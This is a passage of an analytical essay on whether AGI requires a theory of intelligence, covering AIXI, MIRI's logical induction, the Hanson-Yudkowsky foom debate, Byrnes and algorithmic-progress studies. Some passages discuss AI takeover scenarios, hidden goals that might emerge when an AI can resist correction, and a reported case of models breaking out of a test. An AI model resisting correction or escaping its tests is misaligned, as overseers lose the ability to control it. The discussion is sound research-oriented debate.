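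Each extra bit halves a program's weight, which makes the rule an exact version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg illustrate the principle in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives the first four numbers, followed by 58. If a program for that formula is 30 bits longer than one for counting in twos, it gets about a billionth of the weight.

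A predictor using this rule learns quickly. Suppose a program of *K* bits generates a string of 0s and 1s, and the predictor always predicts the digit with more weight behind it. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the remaining weight. With a suitable encoding of programs, the total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program's share of 2^(−*K*) is never eliminated. So the predictor can make at most *K* mistakes, however long the string is.

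### Hutter's formula

Hutter put Solomonoff's weights into Bellman's calculation. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the result in one line, which looks like this if the brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what it ranges over:

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ, *r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ, *r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × Σ(*q*) 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*))

- *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards. The current turn is *k*, and *m* is the last turn of the agent's life.
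- *q* is a program that might be running the environment, and *ℓ*(*q*) is its length in bits.
- The last sum covers every *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ. Here *U* is the reference machine, a computer that can run any program. The condition means that *q*, given these actions, would produce exactly these observations and rewards. Programs that disagree with what has already happened add nothing.
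- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ over *o* and *r* averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the agent's best reply.
- "Arg max" means the action that gives the highest result, as opposed to the result itself.

### A toy case with three programs

Suppose an agent has two buttons, Left and Right, and three presses. In the real formula the list of candidate programs is infinite, but here there are three:

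| Program | Length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 4 | 10 |

Dividing the weights by their total, 7/16, gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the agent plays as well as possible after its first move, it can expect 22.9 points from starting with Left and 18 from starting with Right, so it presses Left.

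Suppose pressing Left yields a reward of 4. That rules out A, even though it was the simplest program, and leaves B with a probability of 2/3 and C with 1/3. The agent has two presses left. Pressing Left twice is certain to yield 8. If the agent presses Right and C is true, it will press Right again and get 20 in total. If B is true, Right yields nothing, and the agent goes back to Left and gets 4. Trying Right therefore yields an average of 1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 4 ≈ 9.3, which is more than 8, so the agent presses Right.

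With only one press left, the agent would have chosen Left, because 4 is more than 1/3 × 10. It experiments only when it has time to use what it learns. This curiosity follows from the formula, so Hutter did not have to add it as a separate rule.

### What Hutter and others proved about it

AIXI earns the most reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more, which follows almost directly from how Hutter defined it. In a particular environment, though, another agent can earn more. In the toy case, if B is true, AIXI wastes a press on Right and earns 8, while an agent that always presses Left earns 12.

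Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence. They defined intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and formally as:

Υ(*π*) = Σ(*μ*) 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that describes environment *μ*. *V* is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. Without that scaling, AIXI would score 10 in the toy case, an agent that always presses Left would score 9.75, and one that always presses Right would score about 1.9.

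By this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is less intelligent than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. Although Deep Blue is far better at chess, the simple program can pick up easy patterns in any setting.

Legg and Hutter use a story to defend giving simple environments more weight. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" At first, a player who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player says yes again, and the man shoots him. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said no and lived. A good measure should reward the choice that was reasonable on the evidence, and this weighting does so on average. The 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* endorses measuring performance across many environments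 but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

A more practical problem is that the weighting makes most of what people want from AGI hardly count, even though the measure is general. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits longer than another's counts about 10³⁰ times less. Running a hospital takes far more bits to describe than the button game, so it barely affects the score.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But this doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing, because for any agent there is some environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else.

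A stronger result is that AIXI learns to predict correctly the consequences of the actions it takes. The result doesn't cover actions it never tries, and AIXI can stop experimenting too soon. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that in some computable environments it never approaches the best possible performance.

### Why no computer can run it

To apply Solomonoff's rule exactly, a computer would have to find every program that fits the data. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, and by Turing's halting theorem, no general method can distinguish these from programs that are just slow. A computer can get closer to AIXI's choice by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how close it is.

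Hutter also designed a limited version of AIXI that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and gives each one *t* steps per turn. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) gives its computation time as about *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, 2^*l* is roughly 10³⁰¹, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe.

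*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that even the ideal version of AIXI ignores something that matters to real minds, the amount of computation it uses. It therefore gains nothing by working something out once and reusing the answer, whereas people learn multiplication tables to avoid redoing the same calculations.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language or, in Hutter's terms, on the reference machine. This matters little for prediction, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length. Changing machines therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

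The choice of machine can greatly affect an agent's decisions. Suppose that on another machine the same three programs keep their lengths, but a fourth program, D, is one bit long and so has a weight of 1/2. In D, pressing Left gives 4 points, and pressing Right ends all rewards. After one press of Left has given 4 points, the probabilities of D, B and C are 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. With two presses remaining, pressing Left is worth 8 points and pressing Right only about 2.5.

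Even an agent with a million presses left would keep pressing Left, because Left gives a reward of 4 whether B, C or D is true and so never produces evidence against D. If C is true, the agent will receive 4 on every press when it could have received 10. A predictor would not get stuck this way, because it keeps receiving data whatever it predicts.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and they proved that one exists for any behaviour a computer can carry out. With such a prior, AIXI sticks to that behaviour as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from it. One of their corollaries is titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid". The machine behind such a prior need not be very strange. If the tiny reward is 1% of the maximum, the machine can imitate an ordinary one with seven extra bits.

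The Legg-Hutter score has the same flaw. Any behaviour that a program can carry out gets nearly the highest possible score on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Researchers could agree to use a natural machine, but nobody has found a good definition of "natural".

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts the claim that Solomonoff's weights are universal with the established view among Bayesian philosophers that learning from experience is justified only relative to some starting assumptions. The result about dogmatic priors supports the philosophers' view, at least for agents.

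Forcing an agent to explore would overcome the dogmatism, but an agent that tries everything will eventually try something fatal. Leike and Hutter note that one such agent has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very harmful or dangerous.

### Legg's theorem: powerful predictors are complex

AIXI is a short theory, but no computer can run it. Perhaps someone could find an equally short theory that a computer could run. Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proved a limit on what such a theory could achieve.

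He takes any predictor that a computer can run and builds a sequence it always gets wrong, by making each digit the opposite of the predictor's guess. If the predictor first guesses 0 and after that always guesses that the last digit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is easy to continue. The program for the sequence is hardly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to flip its guess.

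Every computable predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as simple as itself, so one that can learn every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must be at least roughly *n* bits long. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time and data and only has to stop making mistakes eventually. The limit does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor, because no computer can run it.

Legg then proved that, beyond some level of power, nobody can prove that any particular predictor is that powerful. He estimated that this begins at an *n* of around 1,000. He concluded that "elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist", and he expected work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental.

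The theorem is less damaging to a viable theory than it sounds, because it requires a predictor to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity, including those that take astronomically long to compute. Legg also showed that one short program can eventually learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute. But that program is impractical, since it would need more than 10⁶⁰ steps to make a single prediction after seeing 100 digits. A short predictor that is also fast will always miss some simple, quickly computed pattern.

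So a short, usable theory has to build in an inductive bias that suits the world, for much the same reason that Dr. Ingenia's learning method does. The predictors it produces can be far more complex than the theory itself. A short training program that reads a library of text can produce a network with a trillion parameters, and most of the network's complexity comes from the library. Legg's theorem rules out a short program that can learn everything, but it still allows a short account of how to train a complicated program.

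### An approximation that learned simple games

Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built an agent that imitated AIXI on an ordinary workstation. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) presents it as the first practical agent built from the theory. The agent considered only rules that predict the next bit from the most recent ones, up to 96 bits back in the tests, whereas AIXI considers all programs. It gave simpler rules more weight. To choose actions, it simulated a sample of possible futures and averaged the results rather than examining every one.

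They tested it on nine small games without telling it the rules. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) reports how much practice and thinking time it needed to play at or near the best possible level. Some of the results were:

| Game | Turns of practice | Seconds per move | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
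| Noughts and crosses, against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent played at random except that it always repeated rock after winning with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, which happens a third of the time, and then play paper for a certain win. That win comes once every four turns on average, and the other turns break even on average, so the strategy scores 0.25 per turn. The agent reached that score, while a version that didn't plan as far ahead got 0.20.

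The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could sense only what was near it or in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and his colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because its simple rules could not describe them.

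In 2012 Hutter thought that a variant of the agent might learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, which he said would be sensational. DeepMind came close in 2015, when it published a system that learned 49 Atari games using the same settings for each. Legg and Veness co-authored the paper with many others. But the system was a neural network that learned the value of each action directly, without Solomonoff's weights or a model of the game.

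### Putting the agent inside its world

AIXI acts on its environment from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is running his mind. A real AI runs on a computer that someone can unplug. AIXI cannot properly represent itself as part of its environment, because every hypothesis it considers is a program and no program can compute AIXI.

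An obvious repair is to have the agent treat its own actions as part of the data it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter found that this can fail even in a trivial environment that always gives a reward of 1 for pressing 1 and 0 for pressing 0. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably sure of the reward, though Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would ever choose such a sequence. A small correction to the probabilities lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

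Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further, building on earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their agents predict both the world and their own behaviour, and can reason about other agents that do the same. Suppose two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Whatever the other does, each gains by betraying it, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that treats itself as separate from the world betrays its twin, but one that predicts its own behaviour can see that its twin will do whatever it does, so it cooperates.

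AIXI also plans with a model of its environment, while many practical systems, like DeepMind's Atari player, don't use one. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, designed an ideal agent that predicts only how much reward each action will bring. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally acts at random. They proved that its performance eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best possible if the true prediction is among the hypotheses it considers. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it never acts at random.

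These results repair parts of the theory, but the ideal agents in them still need unlimited computation.

### AIXI as a viable theory

AIXI defines intelligence, provides a measure of it, and partly explains it by treating learning, planning and curiosity as consequences of maximizing reward under uncertainty. By Wang's criteria, the theory is about as compact as possible but not concrete, and its correctness is hard to judge. Ordinary people presumably count as intelligent to some degree under AIXI's measure, but nobody can calculate their scores, which would also depend on the reference machine.

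*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not provide a recipe for a modern engine either. The comparison is too generous to AIXI, because engineers could measure a real engine against Carnot's limit, but nobody can calculate how far a language model falls short of AIXI, or how much the model would gain from twice the memory. AIXI therefore fails the test of applying to machines with limited resources, and it makes few predictions about real machines that a rival theory would not also make, so it isn't yet a viable theory.

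### What later AI took from it

Legg, who helped found DeepMind in 2010, is the most direct link between AIXI and today's AI industry. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) lists DeepMind as his affiliation and describes a practical way to estimate the score. Hutter later joined DeepMind too.

AIXI is also connected to language models through data compression. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8, a computer can store that word in 3 bits, and at a probability of 1/2 it needs only 1 bit. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text, and Solomonoff's rule likewise favours the shortest description of the data. In 2006 Hutter started a contest to compress part of Wikipedia, reasoning that a program would need something like understanding to do it very well.

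Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, argue that training a large network on internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's ideal, and that adding planning would bring it closer to AIXI. This view may help explain why language models work, but it is mostly an interpretation after the fact and doesn't show that anyone needed AIXI to build them. The researchers themselves say that modern AI is arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". They also think engineers may build superintelligence, which they define as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at nearly everything, before anyone fully connects the theory to practice. So two of the people who did most to develop a theory of general intelligence do not accept that building it requires such a theory.

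### How much of the theory was Hutter's

Hutter acknowledged that his theory built on earlier work. He wrote of the half that deals with known environments, "There is nothing remarkable or new here." The other half depends on Solomonoff's weights and on a definition of complexity that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1965. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter describes AIXI as based on "two otherwise unconnected fundamental theories". His contribution was to connect them, 36 years after Solomonoff's papers appeared, and to work out many of the consequences.

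AIXI does not fit the strong form of the single-theorist claim, because Hutter did not produce the whole theory. It comes closer to the weak form, although Solomonoff has at least as good a claim to the decisive idea, since the theory would fail without Solomonoff's weights. The method of planning also existed before AIXI. Other people, often working with Hutter, found many of the theory's faults and ways to fix them, and the 2025 paper on agents that predict themselves has thirteen authors.

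## Yudkowsky, Hanson and MIRI: the search for one deep insight

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in blog posts about whether a small group could find the main ideas behind intelligence, build a machine from them and leave everyone else far behind. This was a more practical hope than AIXI, and Yudkowsky thought it could happen. Hanson expected intelligent machines to come from many people making modest improvements, as most technology does. Yudkowsky's institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very fast.

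### Architecture or content

One of Yudkowsky's main pieces of evidence was the comparison between human and chimpanzee brains. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a very similar design, but humans can do vastly more. He inferred that small improvements in design can bring enormous gains in ability, and that an AI able to redesign itself could make many such improvements in a row. In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky feared that a single AI could go within a few weeks from being unnoticed to being strong enough to take over the world.

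Hanson answered with the story of Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse seen in public. If a few key insights could carry a small team far ahead of the world, they should have carried Engelbart's. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" from the people who make and use them.

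Hanson used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small modular ones. He complained that AI researchers kept rearranging a few old architectures and gave their systems too little content. He imagined a project that found twenty deep insights in a row, each of which doubled its AI's effectiveness. The AI would end up 2²⁰, or about a million, times as effective, but Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough for the takeover Yudkowsky had in mind. He had seen no such run of insights in AI research, and he remarked that the scenario was flattering to "Einstein wannabes".

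They also disagreed about where an AI would get its knowledge. Hanson thought it would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". He had some respect for Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI could start with little more than sound ways of learning from evidence and acquire the rest itself. Hanson was closer to the truth about language models, which get most of their knowledge from human writing, though they learn it by training on text rather than from facts entered by hand.

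When Hanson objected that some systems are just a mass of details, Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was confusing whether compact insights into intelligence exist with whether a group of a given size could find them in a reasonable time. A compact theory of intelligence might exist and still take ten thousand people to discover.

Yudkowsky (2002) had himself written, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, that "intelligence is not the complex expression of a simple principle". He blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that a single discovery would explain the mind the way a single equation can explain many physical phenomena. He pointed out that knowing a bicycle is made of atoms does not tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them. He described the mind as many specialized systems that depend on one another, organized in five levels from code up to deliberate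 thought.

By 2008 he also held that a general AI mostly does not work until all its parts are in place, and then improves abruptly. If so, a small group would need a whole set of insights and would have little to show for the first few. That is harder to reconcile with the claim that one person could supply the theory than a need for one deep insight would be. The group would also have few ways to tell whether it was on the right track.

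### The case against building a mind nobody understands

Yudkowsky attacked the idea of building AI without a theory in a post called "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". He listed five popular proposals:

1. Buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it.
2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
3. Type in an enormous number of common-sense facts.
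4. Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
5. Imitate natural selection on a gigantic computer.

He thought all five appealed to people because they seemed to make understanding intelligence unnecessary. But he conceded that the last two would eventually work, although evolving an AI might take a computer the size of the Moon. So even in 2008 he did not think a theory of intelligence was strictly necessary to build AGI.

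Yudkowsky objected partly that researchers who could not trace the steps from their method to intelligence had no good reason to expect success, just as an alchemist who could not explain why a recipe should yield gold had no right to expect that it would. He added that not understanding a neural network cannot be what makes it work. And if somebody did build a mind this way, nobody could predict that it would do any good; for all its makers knew, he wrote, it might go out and slaughter orphans.

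The first proposal on Yudkowsky's list has aged much better than he expected. AI companies bought enormous computers and ran neural networks on them, although they also needed better networks and a large amount of human writing. When the website LessWrong reran the post, a reader replied that machine learning routinely produces programs that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. Yudkowsky could answer that a success does not prove the builders had good grounds for expecting one. That is true, but engineers can build a working machine without having good grounds to expect that it will work.

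### MIRI's attempt to get the theory first

Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Hanson described the plan in 2008 as designing an AI clean enough in theory that its makers could nearly prove what it would value once it became powerful. That required mathematics nobody had, such as an account of how a reasoner with limited time should think.

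The best-known result comes from *Logical Induction* (2016), in which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three other MIRI researchers asked how to assign probabilities to statements of logic and mathematics that nobody has yet proved or refuted. For example, a person who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a 10% probability to the claim that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory forbids this because it assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Under that theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In logic, a true mathematical statement follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. So if the digit is a 7, a perfectly rational reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

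Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this assumption with a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Suppose a program will output a single number, and the reasoner prices both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 in total. At most one of the shares can pay out, so the trader keeps at least 20 cents, and knows this without running the program.

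Traders can exploit statistical errors too. Suppose the reasoner prices each share in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, for a series of large values of *n*. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader who keeps selling these shares, waiting for each to settle before selling the next, receives 30 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. After a thousand sales the trader is about $200 ahead, and the profit can grow without limit. If the price were 5 cents, the trader could profit just as reliably by buying. To avoid such losses, the reasoner's prices must settle near 10 cents, unless somebody finds a fast way to predict the digits.

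Roughly, a reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader who calculates quickly and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits by betting against it. "Quickly" means the same here as in the Ingenia theorem. The criterion weakens an older test of rationality, which required that nobody at all could find a set of bets on which the reasoner was certain to lose.

The five researchers also gave a program that meets the criterion. It works through a list of all the fast trading strategies, adding more each day and giving each a limited budget. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the strategies together can gain no more than 2^(−*n*) dollars. Such prices exist because the strategies must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … dollars never add up to more than $1, so no strategy on the list can get rich.

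Many kinds of good reasoning follow from this one rule. The reasoner learns patterns in mathematics long before it can prove them, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Given unlimited time, it predicts at least as well as Solomonoff's rule, up to a fixed amount of error. A computer can run it, but so slowly that Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "ultimately impractical". Most of the guarantees concern the very long run, and the algorithm makes no decisions, including what to think about next. By Wang's criteria, this is a compact and probably correct theory of one part of reasoning, but an engineer could build very little with it.

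In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research, most of it unpublished, to find foundations for AI that people could understand and direct more easily than neural networks. In December 2020 it said the work had largely failed, and that neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI's director, Nate Soares, had enough hope in it to continue. In January 2024 MIRI said research on keeping AI under control was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it put policy and public communication ahead of technical work.

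A small organization's failure to find a theory is weak evidence that none exists, but better evidence that finding one is slower than improving AI without one. Between the paper on logical induction and the 2024 announcement, companies went from networks that could barely write a coherent paragraph to language models that could pass professional exams, without the kind of theory MIRI was looking for.

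### Safety may need a theory even if construction does not

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the process that adjusts a network's parameters, but not what the resulting numbers do. They expect this process to produce superhuman AI if companies keep going. In 2008, Yudkowsky had objected that building a mind without understanding it was unlikely to succeed, and that nobody could predict what such a mind would do. The argument now relies only on the second objection.

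Training rewards a network for its behaviour on training examples. Many different internal goals could produce the same good behaviour on those examples, so a company cannot tell from that behaviour which goals it has created. The difference might appear only in situations that training did not cover, such as when the AI is powerful enough to resist correction. Trial and error works when people can survive the errors, as the Wright brothers mostly could with their gliders. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would not survive such errors with a superhuman AI, so they want governments to stop anyone from building one.

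AI companies can reply that they learn from the failures of weaker models, which people do survive. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test. The two sides disagree about whether those lessons carry over to much stronger systems, and no test of a weak model can fully settle that question.

But the argument does not show that safety requires a theory of general intelligence. A company needs to predict how one kind of system will behave as it becomes more capable. A theory of how training shapes a network's goals, or a reliable way to read those goals from its parameters, might be enough. Fermi controlled his reactor with a theory of how the number of neutrons in it would change, which left much about the nucleus unexplained. Even a complete theory of intelligence might not help if Deutsch is right that nobody can prove in advance what an AGI will never think.

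### Byrnes: a simple core that nobody has found

Some researchers still expect the kind of leap that Yudkowsky described in 2008. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models do not have it. He counts a machine as AGI only if it can do things like found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He thinks language models will never be able to do this, however large they become.

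Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million repeated units that all run roughly the same learning algorithm and contain almost no knowledge at the start. People used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. The instructions for building it also have to fit in the genome. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful method of learning is still undiscovered. The programmer John Carmack also thinks the code for an AGI could be short.

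Byrnes expects very fast progress once somebody finds the algorithm. He guesses that training a machine to human level would take one gaming graphics card, and that going from a system hardly anyone finds interesting to one far beyond human ability would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. He argues that language models became useful early because they imitate people who already know things. A brain-like system would have to learn everything from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the work would be in getting it to human level, and going further would take little more than extra training.

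The cortex is weaker evidence than it seems. Yudkowsky used it in 2002 to argue the opposite, because anatomists divide it into 52 distinct areas on each side. The genome does not settle the matter either, because its roughly three billion letters can hold about 750 megabytes, far more than the code that trains a language model. Simple ideas can also take a long time to find and get working, a point made in one reply to Byrnes. According to that reply, a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research.

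Another person noted in reply that several newer network designs match the standard one without clearly beating it, which suggests that they all face the same limit and that most gains come from size. But a third person answered that the limit might come from the approach these designs share, in which case the cortex could still be doing something better.

Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm by pointing out that people overlooked wheels on suitcases for a long time. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859 that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He adds that a proof can be very hard to find and still look simple once found.

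Like Byrnes, some prominent AI researchers think that something is missing. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Yann LeCun does not expect larger language models alone to reach human level, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that AI has returned to an "age of research". The article also reports little hard evidence that making models larger will stop working soon.

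### How much progress came from a few large ideas

Measurements of algorithmic progress provide a partial test of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. They show how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one. An influential 2024 estimate put the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000 times. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced that improvement.

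They first took a small modern network and replaced one part at a time with an older version, measuring how much more computation the network then needed to predict text equally well. For most parts, the older version needed less than twice as much. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they came to a 21.7-fold improvement over the older type of network, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. Small inventions of this kind could not explain a factor of 22,000.

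So Gundlach and colleagues trained two types of network at a range of sizes. The older one, the LSTM, processes a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words. The transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017, can draw directly on all the earlier words when it processes each new one. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. To see how this can happen, suppose an old method needs *C* operations to reach some level of accuracy, and a new one needs *C*^0.8. Where the old method needs 10⁵ operations, the new one needs 10⁴, so it is 10 times as efficient. Where the old method needs 10¹⁰, the new one needs 10⁸, so it is 100 times as efficient without any change to the method.

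In the experiments the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of accuracy and 29 times at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the computing budgets of 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between a network's size and its training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
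| All the smaller changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. Two changes that each bring a tenfold gain give a hundredfold gain together, and each gets half the credit. On this accounting, the first two rows, one invention and one correction, make up 88% of the total.

These numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget was more than a million times the computation at which the fitted curves begin. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The total is still short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, which could account for some of the difference. They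 also left out the later training that teaches models to reason.

Hanson would have asked about the data. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took a published network design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of design and text. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better text improved efficiency by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Larger models may gain less from carefully chosen text, because they have the capacity to learn from poor text as well.

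The two studies are compatible, because Patel and Han's oldest design was already a transformer. Together they suggest that one very large idea arrived in 2017, and that for years afterwards better content mattered more than better architecture, at least for small models. Yudkowsky's side can cite the first part as support, and Hanson's side can cite the second. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 have produced a combined gain of less than 10 times. He takes this as modest support for his own forecast, since it suggests that once researchers have the right idea, they soon get close to the best it can do.

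Other estimates differ enormously. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model's ability may fall by a factor of 60 each year. A critic replied that this estimate depends mostly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods.

None of these measurements shows that anyone needed a theory. The transformer was a large idea about how to arrange a network, and a research team can find such an arrangement by experiment without knowing what makes a system intelligent. The results are more informative about small groups. If a method's advantage grows with computation, a group with few computers may see only a modest gain and drop an idea that would have made a large difference with more computation. Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm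 avoids this problem only if it can run on a gaming card.

Even then, a small group might not keep its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that most of the time between the invention of modern neural networks and their success was spent scaling up, and that the large companies have already scaled up. Any of these companies that believed in a new method could quickly give it enough computing power to train a network the size of a human brain.

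## Language models: general ability built without a theory

Language models are the main evidence against the claim that building AGI requires a theory of intelligence. Whether they refute it depends on how much their builders understood beforehand and whether the models count as AGI.

### What the builders chose

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its error on a token, called the loss, is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. At *p* = 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at *p* = 0.9 it is 0.11. For most of the training, the only goal the builders set is to lower the average loss.

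They lower it by gradient descent, which is the small, repeated adjustment of parameters that training consists of. For each parameter *w*, the rule is:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × (slope of the loss at *w*)

Suppose only "mat" or "moon" can follow "the cat sat on the", and the network gives "mat" a probability of *e*^*w* / (*e*^*w* + 1). At *w* = 0, the probability is 0.5 and the slope of the loss is −0.5. With a step size *η* of 0.4, *w* rises to 0.2, the probability rises to 0.55, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60.

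Calculus guarantees that a small enough step of this kind helps, but not that a huge number of steps will produce a good network, or that the network will do well on text it has not seen. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly. This showed that the networks could memorize their training examples, and nobody could fully explain why they did more than memorize when the labels were real. Researchers are still working on a theory of training that would explain it.

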